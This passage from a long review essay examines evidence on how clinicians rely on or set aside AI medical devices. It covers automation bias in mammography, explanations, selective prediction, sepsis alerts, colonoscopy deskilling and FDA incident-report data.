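| Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The mammography experiment can't show how many errors the wrong suggestions caused, because the radiologists never read a mammogram without a suggestion. Reviews often describe the result as a fall in accuracy from about 80% to as little as 20%, but the 80% already includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

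The aneurysm study did include unaided readings, and its very experienced readers didn't change their ratings at all. One reason may be that a reader can inspect the marked artery and recognise a normal variation, whereas the boundary between two BI-RADS categories partly depends on judgement. However, each level of experience had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually reluctant to change ratings could account for much of the difference.

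Less expert users seem to be at greater risk in other fields too. According to *What's the Difference?*, Kücking and colleagues found non-specialists especially likely to accept incorrect AI recommendations. This matters for devices such as OsteoDetect and DermaSensor, which family doctors may use because they lack a specialist's training.

Some of what researchers call automation bias could be ordinary deference to a second opinion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI.

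### Cancers that the software did not mark

The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw an explicit wrong answer. A detection aid can also mislead by marking nothing, a risk the FDA listed when it authorised OsteoDetect. The most direct test of that risk so far was done in England.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the national breast screening programme read 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program from Lunit. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the program got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 harmless mammograms it had marked.

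On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about 10 cancers) without the software to 39% (five or six) with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with the software (0.44) than without it (0.47), which suggests that the readers searched a little less actively.

Surprisingly, readers raised fewer false alarms on the 14 harmless mammograms when the software wrongly marked something, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. The researchers suggest in *Radiology* that readers may dismiss false marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). But that would explain only why the marks did no harm, not why readers did better than they had alone.

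The program's suspicion scores may explain this. It gave each marked region a score out of 100 and displayed any mark that scored 10 or more. In one published example, a normal mammogram had three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers raised a false alarm without the software, and only two did with it. A reader who was already worried about that image could have found a score of 35 reassuring. If so, readers were following the AI both in the cases the researchers labeled "false positive" and in those they labeled "false negative," and the labels make that hard to see.

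Every reader used the AI in the second round, so the lower sensitivity and higher specificity could also have come from a general shift towards recalling fewer women between the two rounds. The study would have been more convincing if half the readers had started with the AI.

In a 2025 Dutch eye-tracking experiment, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without, according to Technology Networks. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* adds that they spent more time on the areas the software flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software has marked the cancer, but if it misses one, the radiologist spends less time on the area that contains it. The labelling relies on the radiologist to search those unmarked areas.

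### Why the rates of harm differ so much

In the largest recent trial, wrong AI advice did almost no harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. With the model, their odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high. In 0.6% of observations they became less accurate after seeing its output, and in 0.2% they clearly adopted its wrong answer.

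Other recent experiments found much higher rates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, reports that wrong AI advice overturned a correct first assessment at a rate of 7%. In an Italian mammography experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, radiologists followed the AI in 36.1% of cases where it showed them a wrong recommendation first, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026).

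These figures conflict much less than they seem to, because they are shares of different totals. The lung trial counted harm among all observations, most of which presumably came with correct advice. Pesapane's team counted only cases with wrong advice, which it had created by changing 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

If an AI gives wrong recommendations on 300 of 1,000 mammograms and radiologists follow 36% of those recommendations, they make 108 errors as a result. If it is wrong on only 20 and they follow the same share, they make about seven. A hospital estimating harm therefore needs to know both how often its software is wrong and how often its doctors follow the wrong advice.

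But clinicians may follow wrong advice more readily when it is rare. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of the test cases, often enough to make an attentive radiologist suspicious. A doctor whose software is wrong once a month has little reason to expect the next error. Experiments with many planted errors therefore exaggerate how many mistakes a good device will cause doctors to make, but they could underestimate the chance that a doctor will fail to catch any given error by the device.

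The recent trials all found that clinicians of every level of experience sometimes give up a correct answer for a wrong one. They also suggest that AI improves accuracy overall when it is right most of the time. Their results on time pressure differed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to worsen the bias's effect on performance. In the experiment on false confirmation, pathologists were less affected by false confirmation when they were under time pressure.

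These results do not cover every kind of cleared device. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, nobody has yet tested how sonographers respond to deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scan a patient. The mammography figures are a poor guide to how sonographers would behave, because they have to judge a moving image, whereas a mammogram can be re-examined at any time.

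### Correct advice that clinicians set aside

Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because it leaves clinicians no worse off than they were without the software. A statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls rejecting AI output "algorithmic aversion" and treats it as the counterpart of automation bias.

One sign of under-reliance is that a clinician using an AI is less accurate than the AI alone. If she saw its answer every time, she must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. Clinicians who read wrist X-rays with OsteoDetect seem to have done this.

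Experiments with general-purpose language models show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. But doctors have to write their own questions to a chatbot, so they may never have seen the good answers that GPT-4 gave by itself.

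In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's probabilities for findings on chest X-rays. On average, the radiologists' accuracy did not improve. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image, so they counted some of the same information twice.

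The effect of AI assistance also varies widely around the average. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu and colleagues found that some radiologists did better with AI and others did worse. Experience, specialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

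This result and Dratsch's finding that experience gives some protection can both hold, because the experiments measured different things. Dratsch's figures describe how people respond to wrong advice, while Yu's describe the net effect of right and wrong advice together. A junior radiologist could lose more accuracy than a senior one when the AI is wrong, gain more when it is right, and end up with the same overall benefit. Job titles are therefore a poor way for a hospital to decide who should have the software. It would learn more by testing each radiologist on past cases with known answers.

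### Explanations

The evidence that explanations solve these two problems is weak. Many designers expect them to, since a clinician who sees the software's reasons should be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, tested the idea with written patient cases. Some clinicians received advice from models that the researchers had made systematically biased. According to *AI Consilium*, the biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Consistent bias is a more realistic threat than random errors, because software can learn a misleading pattern from its training data and repeat it for every similar patient.

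Pesapane's experiment was much more encouraging. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the model. When the AI gave a wrong recommendation before the radiologists had decided, they followed it 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The rate fell most for the two least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

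Heatmaps may not halve such errors in clinical use. The heatmap session seems to have come last, after the radiologists had already read each mammogram twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers had also altered the recommendations, while the heatmaps presumably still showed what the model had responded to, so a radiologist could have noticed that the two didn't match. When a real device makes a mistake, the heatmap and the recommendation come from the same faulty analysis and may agree.

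More general research on AI advice suggests that explanations often make people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell correct advice from incorrect.

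*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used Schemmer's two measures and found a trade-off that a single score for appropriate reliance would have hidden. Participants who saw similar examples corrected more of their own mistakes than those who saw which features had mattered, but were worse than participants who had no explanation at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

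Explanations can also change how much clinicians trust a program without changing how often they agree with it. Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, showed 47 intensive care doctors three cases in a simulated program for predicting bloodstream infection. One version displayed the measurements that doctors normally use, and another displayed those that had most influenced the algorithm's predictions. Doctors reported trusting the program less when they saw the second set, but they agreed with its predictions about equally often in each version.

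That result is relevant to Sepsis ImmunoScore, whose screen lists the measurements that raised or lowered the score. Such a list could make doctors less comfortable without making them more careful. Katzburg's experiment can't settle this, because all the predictions it showed were correct, so a doctor who trusted the program blindly would have been right every time.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues tested a richer kind of explanation with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians (*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, 2026). Their system, AICare, lets the doctor trace a patient's risk over time and open the data behind it. The doctors found the work less demanding and became more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same. More confidence is only an improvement if the doctor is also right more often, so favourable comments from users aren't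 enough reason for a hospital to buy such a system.

Results depend heavily on the task and the interface. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of explanations and similar aids across studies as "often mixed and inconsistent". None of the experiments supports using an explanation in place of the checks that a device's label requires.

### Showing the output after the first reading

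In second reading, clinicians form their own opinion before they see the AI's, which is supposed to keep the AI from influencing it. Pesapane's team tested this too, showing the wrong recommendation from the start in half of the altered cases and after an initial reading in the other half.

When the wrong recommendation came second, radiologists changed a correct first answer to match it in 33.9% of cases, compared with the 36.1% who followed it when it came first. Reading the case unaided first therefore seems to have given little protection. The comparison even slightly favors reading unaided first, because the 36.1% includes mistakes radiologists would have made anyway, while the 33.9% includes only correct answers they gave up.

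The second figure also sets an upper limit on Schemmer's measure of self-reliance. Radiologists abandoned 61 correct answers in 180 cases, so they kept at most 66% of their correct first answers, and less if any of the 180 first answers were wrong.

Six radiologists are too few to show that the order never matters. The researchers still recommend that radiologists read unaided first and write down their impression before seeing the AI's output. The written record could help if radiologists are reluctant to contradict themselves, and a hospital could use it to see who changed their minds and whether they were right to.

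A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), which *AI Consilium* summarises, also compared AI as a first and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with AI in either order than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The trial gives no strong reason to prefer one order, though it tested a language model that discusses cases, and its results may not apply to devices that mark areas on a mammogram.

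Clinicians also change their minds for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their first judgement, or that they had another reason. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. Second reading is intended to make trainees look again at spots they overlooked, but those who only become more confident have learned nothing new about the breast.

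### Warnings and training

Clinicians often receive a warning that software makes mistakes, which is the easiest remedy to provide but has the least evidence behind it. According to RSNA, the society that published his mammography experiment, Dratsch afterward suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment did not test any of these suggestions.

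Later results give some reason to doubt that suspicion scores and warnings keep clinicians from following wrong AI advice. Taib's readers saw a score with each mark, but they still missed many more of the unmarked cancers, which had no scores to alert them. According to Zhu and colleagues, Gaube's experiment found that novices tended to follow incorrect advice even when they claimed to be sceptical of AI, so a warning that only makes people more sceptical may not change what they do.

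Training on actual mistakes seems more promising. A hospital could show new users cases that its own software got wrong, so that they learn what its errors look like. Pesapane's team proposes similar training, built around cases where readers and the AI disagree. None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to such training, so its effect is still unknown.

### Withholding output that is likely to be wrong

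If clinicians can't reliably reject wrong output, the software could withhold output that is likely to be wrong, which researchers call *selective prediction*. This is attractive because clinicians don't have to do anything new. When the software withholds its output, they should simply decide as they would have without the AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether clinicians do that. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine, and gave each one nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a long-term lung disease) often cause this condition. A patient may have several of these diseases or none, and each needs its own treatment.

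Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, a model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three causes. Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that was probably wrong. The researchers randomly chose 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the same predictions, except that a message saying the model "defers to you" replaced those that were probably wrong.

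The results below cover only the diagnoses on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left without a treatment they needed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding those predictions brought unnecessary treatment down nearly to its level without AI. But of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians failed to give it to 42 when the model withheld its prediction, compared with 31 when there was no AI, a statistically significant difference. Untreated pneumonia can be more dangerous than unnecessary antibiotics.

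The claim in the paper's full title that selective prediction "increases false negatives" is true only in comparison with having no AI. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions omitted needed treatments just as often as those given selective prediction, at 41%. So a hospital that already uses an AI would expect switching to selective prediction to prevent some unnecessary treatment without changing how often needed treatment is missed.

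The evidence that withholding predictions improves accuracy is also weaker than it looks. Jabbour and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly lower than without AI when clinicians saw wrong predictions, but not when the model withheld them. The paper doesn't directly test the difference between these two results (50% and 55%), which could be due to chance.

When the model showed no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Or they may have focused on the predictions that remained on the screen. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may treat the heart failure and overlook the pneumonia.

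The undertreatment was concentrated among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a clinical decision support tool. Their false-negative rate was 13 percentage points higher with selective prediction than without AI, compared with 2 points higher for the 78 who had used one. Perhaps clinicians learn from experience what a deferral means. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare such groups.

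The experiment gave selective prediction an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every incorrect prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real device has no correct diagnosis to check against, so it would show some incorrect predictions and hide more of the correct ones. Its results would probably be worse.

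Other features of the study make it harder to say how large the effect would be in a hospital. The clinicians received a $50 gift card, spent a median of about 20 minutes on the nine cases combined, and could not re-examine a patient or order another test. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to errors in the later cases. The researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy in advance as their main outcome, but the paper's main text reports treatment decisions. This probably makes little difference, because they report similar trends for both.

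Some cleared devices, such as Sepsis ImmunoScore and stroke triage software, already give no result for some patients, usually because of missing data or poor images. A doctor should treat such a patient as untested. The clinicians in Jabbour's study got an explicit message that the decision was theirs, and many still undertreated patients. A stroke program that sends no alert could well be easier to misread than that message.

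### Whether anyone has tested the label

None of these experiments tested whether the instructions on a cleared device's label change what clinicians do. To test that, researchers would have to give the instructions to some clinicians, withhold them from others and compare what the two groups did.

Jabbour's selective-prediction study comes closest to testing the kind of caveat found in many indications for use. Before they could continue, clinicians in the selective-prediction group had to choose the correct meaning of a deferral from three options. The correct answer was that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that clinicians should make their own assessment. This is much like the caveats in many indications, but stronger than most in practice because clinicians couldn't skip it. The rate of omitted treatment was still 11 percentage points higher than without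 AI.

That result is discouraging for anyone relying on a sentence in a manual, but it doesn't prove that the instruction was useless. Every clinician in the group had to pass the check, so the omissions might have been even more common without it. Some clinicians may also have chosen the right answer without really taking it in.

A proper test would not be difficult to run. For example, researchers could send simulated stroke alerts to specialists and print ContaCT's instruction to view the full images on the alerts that half of them receive. The cases would include false alarms and blockages the software had missed. The researchers could then record who opened the full images before deciding on treatment, and how often each group decided wrongly.

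## How clinicians use the devices in hospitals and clinics

A survey reported by Healthcare Brew in September 2025 found that about 88% of 233 health-system executives said their organisation used AI. That figure covers AI of any kind, not only cleared devices, and an executive may not know whether doctors look at the output. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing clinicians, counting their responses to alerts, measuring their work before and after the software was installed, and reading incident reports. Some of the most detailed evidence is about sepsis alerts and colonoscopy.

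### A sepsis alert that clinicians answered

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States between October 2018 and April 2019. All of them used TREWS, a program that monitors patients' electronic records and alerts staff to possible sepsis.

TREWS was very probably not a cleared device at the time. The FDA authorised the first device of its type, Sepsis ImmunoScore, about five years later. Bayesian Health, which is listed among the paper's affiliations, obtained clearance after that. The interviews therefore show how clinicians treat this kind of software, but not whether they follow indications that the FDA has reviewed.

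Before TREWS, the hospital had a pop-up alert based on fixed rules. One physician called it "irritating" because it prompted him to reorder a blood test whenever he opened the chart, even after he had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Everyone interviewed preferred TREWS. Most could not explain how it differed from the old alert, and some wrongly believed it also checked measurements against fixed thresholds. They used it anyway, and said understanding the calculation for a particular patient would not change their decisions.

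Clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes". In the emergency department, it helped them decide which patient to see next. Physicians said that when they disagreed with an alert, they went by their own judgement, partly because they could examine the patient and the system could not.

The makers of cleared sepsis software want doctors to behave this way, but people are poor at judging how much they rely on a tool, and the experiments with wrong advice give reason to doubt their accounts. Several of Henry's interviewees worried about over-reliance. One said that many people would quickly let a tool tell them what to do and stop assessing the patient, adding, "I've seen it happen".

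Usage records are better evidence of whether clinicians respond at all. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. According to Henry and colleagues, users of most alert systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff to handle them.

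The 89% counts both a bedside examination and a hurried click as an evaluation, so it shows how often clinicians attended to alerts but not how good their decisions were. Only 38% of the evaluated alerts led to a confirmation of sepsis, so clinicians also evaluated more than 17,000 alerts for patients without confirmed sepsis.

The developers held each alert back until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians had asked for something they could verify at the bedside. The delay meant that clinicians got less early warning. The hospital's staff had also helped to adjust the system, and Bayesian Health stood to gain from a good result, so other hospitals shouldn't assume that their clinicians will be as responsive.

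### Trust that depends on agreement

The second interview study is about CONCERN, a program that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. It shows a green, yellow or red circle beside each patient's name. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight nurses and nine physicians or other prescribers at two hospitals that were still evaluating the program.

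Clinicians trusted CONCERN more when its colour matched their own impression of the patient. A nurse said she would trust it less if the circle was green when she was worried about a patient. Others minded such disagreement less because they treated the colour as one piece of information among many.

Clinicians judge software by whether its output matches their own conclusions because they often have no other way to assess it during a shift. But the software can improve their decisions only when its output differs from their conclusions and is correct. These cases lower their trust in it, at least until they learn what happened to the patient.

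Agreement with CONCERN is particularly weak evidence because the program analyses nurses' charting rather than the vital signs themselves. It looks at how often nurses record vital signs, how often they write notes and what the notes contain, on the theory that worried nurses chart differently. If a nurse is worried and checks the patient more often, her own charting may turn the circle red. One nurse suggested she could cite a red score as evidence that a patient needed intervention. A doctor who heard both her concern and the score might count the same worry twice, much as a doctor using Sepsis ImmunoScore could count a fever twice.

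### Polyp detection on days without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether months of using AI make clinicians worse at working without it, which interviews can't show. In late 2021, four Polish centres joined a trial in which polyp-detection software from Olympus switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The team compared colonoscopies done at these centres in the three months before the software arrived with those done on days when it was off in the next three months.

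The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

| | Before AI | After AI arrived, software off | After AI arrived, software on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
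| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less motivated, focused and responsible when they search without them.

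The last column of the table is a reason to doubt this explanation. If the software helps and doctors had only become worse at searching without it, they should have found adenomas more often with it than they did before it was introduced. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. In Poland, the rate with AI was three points lower than the rate before AI was introduced, although chance could explain that gap. Something else may have lowered detection after the introduction, whether or not doctors were using AI.

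A heavier workload is one possible explanation for the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have withdrawn the camera faster, but the team had no data on withdrawal times. The later patients also included more men, which should have raised detection, and the reason for the examination was unknown for about 40% of the later unassisted group.

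Regression to the mean may also have contributed. The centre with the highest original rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, and an unusually good three months would tend to be followed by a worse three months anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies.

Many trials of polyp software compare doctors using AI with the same doctors working without it on other days. The Polish team argues that such trials exaggerate the benefit if regular use weakens doctors' unaided performance. In Poland, a comparison limited to the period after the software was introduced would have shown detection rising from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, even though the rate had been higher than both before the introduction.

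The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find deskilling. In it, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with GI Genius, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

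| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, their results were about the same as before they had it, once the team had adjusted for differences between patients.

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the AI was removed had a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. It makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two teams counted different kinds of polyp.

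Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, patients would be most at risk when a doctor who normally uses AI works for a day without it, for example because the equipment has failed.

AI might also help doctors learn endoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with the software did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

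### What incident reports say about misuse

Companies must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and anyone else may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In 2023 the Macquarie team that classified devices by autonomy analysed 266 of these reports, from January 2015 to October 2021, involving 25 machine-learning devices.

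The researchers read each report and decided whether the main cause was the device or the way someone used it. They also recorded whether the report described harm.

| | Harm | No harm | Total | Share with harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use problems | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| Device problems | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |

In these reports, a use problem was about four times as likely as a device problem to involve harm. The *relative risk*, 10/18 divided by 33/248, was 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

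A few judgements could change the ratio noticeably because there were only 18 use problems. If the researchers had classed three of the ten harmful problems as harmless, the ratio would have been 2.9. That would still be a substantial difference, but the ratio has a more serious weakness than the small number of problems.

Companies have to report a malfunction that could injure someone, even if no one was hurt. They are much less likely to hear about a doctor misusing a working device if no one is harmed. Harmless misuse is therefore probably missing from the database far more often than harmless malfunctions are, which inflates the ratio. The 4.2 describes only the reports that reached the FDA and doesn't measure how dangerous misuse is each time it occurs.

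The comparison also has little to do with clinicians accepting wrong advice. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, mostly because of mechanical faults. The harms included patients being struck by a moving arm and having X-rays repeated after a scan stopped midway. Only 25 reports listed an algorithm error as the cause, and only one of the 266 involved a detection aid.

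Eleven of the use problems were mistakes in operating a device or giving it information. In one case, someone planning radiotherapy on a small laptop screen accidentally moved the target area, and a colleague approved the plan without noticing. Human checking failed here, but not because anyone deferred to an AI's opinion.

The other seven were uses that went against the device's instructions, six of them by consumers, not clinicians. Five people used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and received a result of "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor checks the heart's rhythm, which can be normal during a heart attack, and its labelling says that it does not detect heart attacks. The sixth complained after discovering that the device was unsuitable for people with pacemakers. In the only case involving a clinician, someone gave a patient the insulin that a dosing program recommended but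 not the accompanying carbohydrate, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low.

The team's search included stroke-detection programs but found no reports about them. Six months after the search period ended, the FDA warned doctors about misusing those programs. Misuse may have harmed few patients, or the harm may have gone unreported. For example, a neurologist might decide not to review a scan because the program gave no alert, and the patient might turn out to have a blocked artery. The neurologist may regard this as a missed diagnosis rather than a device problem, and the company may never hear of it.

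### Problems that never become a report

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices with 510(k) clearance. They linked reports to 823 devices, but most reports concerned a few products. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but their table doesn't support that, since the four most common product codes together account for 776 reports, or 82%. Two products received almost two-thirds of all the reports. One identifies microbes in a laboratory and the other measures blood sugar at home, so we can't learn much from those reports about radiologists reading scans.

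The reports leave out much of what an investigator would need. None included the location of the event, and 610 lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional. The categories can also be misleading. Two reports were categorized as deaths, but in both the relatives or the company indicated that the device had nothing to do with the death. In another report, a heart analysis wrongly came back negative and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the mistake to one of its human analysts, not to the software.

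The main problem is that many failures of AI can't be seen in a single case, and more complete forms would not solve it. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be good, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but no individual report would show this.

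Under-reliance is even less likely to be reported. If doctors find a triage program useless and ignore it, the program hasn't malfunctioned, so nobody has a reason to file a report. Over-reliance is also hard to detect, because a radiologist who skims an unmarked mammogram and misses a cancer may not realise that the missing mark influenced her.

The reports also cannot show which device is safer, because nobody records how often clinicians use each one. Ten reports would be reassuring for a program that runs on a million scans, but not for one that runs on a thousand. A conscientious company may also report more than a careless one.

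Recalls are a different source of evidence because they happen only when a company acts on a problem. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024. The team also checked MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for problems with each device. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a usage problem on file (39%) and 31 of the other 872 (4%).

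The analysis doesn't show that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls", which is the conclusion in the paper's abstract. The researchers recorded whether anyone had ever reported a usage problem with a device, not why the company recalled it. Among recalled devices, usage problems were barely more common than software faults (11 devices) or faulty output (10), and one device could have several kinds of problem. After adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated risk of recall was 3.3 times as high for devices with usage problems, but the uncertainty interval (0.97 to 10.71) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

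An earlier count, which Healthcare Brew describes, found 182 recall events for 60 AI devices up to November 2024. Companies attributed 109 of them to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to functional delays or failures. Misuse does not appear among the main reasons, but a recall may be a poor remedy for misuse because the software could be working as its maker intended.

Ren's data also show how much the incident databases miss. The team found no matching report or notice for 826 of the 903 devices, yet companies had recalled 22 of these. About half of the recalled devices therefore had no incident on file in either source. (Some of the gap may come from devices whose names the search failed to match.)

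### Why clinicians depart from the instructions

Some clinicians don't know the instructions. The FDA raised this concern about stroke software, and Henry's interviews make it plausible. Some of the clinicians interviewed still misunderstood how TREWS worked after using it for months. That mistake seems harmless, but not knowing which blood vessels a stroke program covers is much more dangerous. Regular use won't necessarily correct this gap in knowledge, because the program doesn't indicate when a blockage is in a vessel it doesn't cover.

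Even clinicians who know the instructions can lack the time to follow them. TREWS could show which measurements had contributed most to an alert, but clinicians seldom had time to explore such features. Henry and colleagues conclude that people build trust mostly through training, conversations with colleagues and published studies, rather than while making a decision. If so, many clinicians will have decided how much to trust the software before they see a warning that appears only with the result.

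Clinicians tend to stop responding when alerts are frequent. The old sepsis alert repeated even after doctors had answered it, and Henry's team cites evaluations of similar alerts in which fewer than 20% of the flagged patients had sepsis. TREWS was right more often, and its users answered most of its alerts. This is consistent with clinicians responding more to accurate alerts, but the hospital changed the interface, the training and the algorithm together, so the comparison can't show which changes mattered.

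The way a device presents its output also matters. Some of the Norwegian endoscopists found the sound that GI Genius makes especially disturbing but were less bothered by the box on the screen. False marks could be exhausting. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that dislike of the software may help explain why the experienced doctors did no better with it, although these doctors may have had little to gain. A distracting sound would be easy to silence, but a doctor who has stopped looking at the boxes no longer benefits from the device at all.

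A few departures from recommended use come from habit or convenience. The Norwegian doctors had been advised to switch GI Genius on when they started to withdraw the camera, but two of the 13 said they left it running throughout the examination. This probably did no harm, but the figure is one of the few counts of clinicians using a cleared product differently from how they had learned to use it.

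### Training, local testing and monitoring

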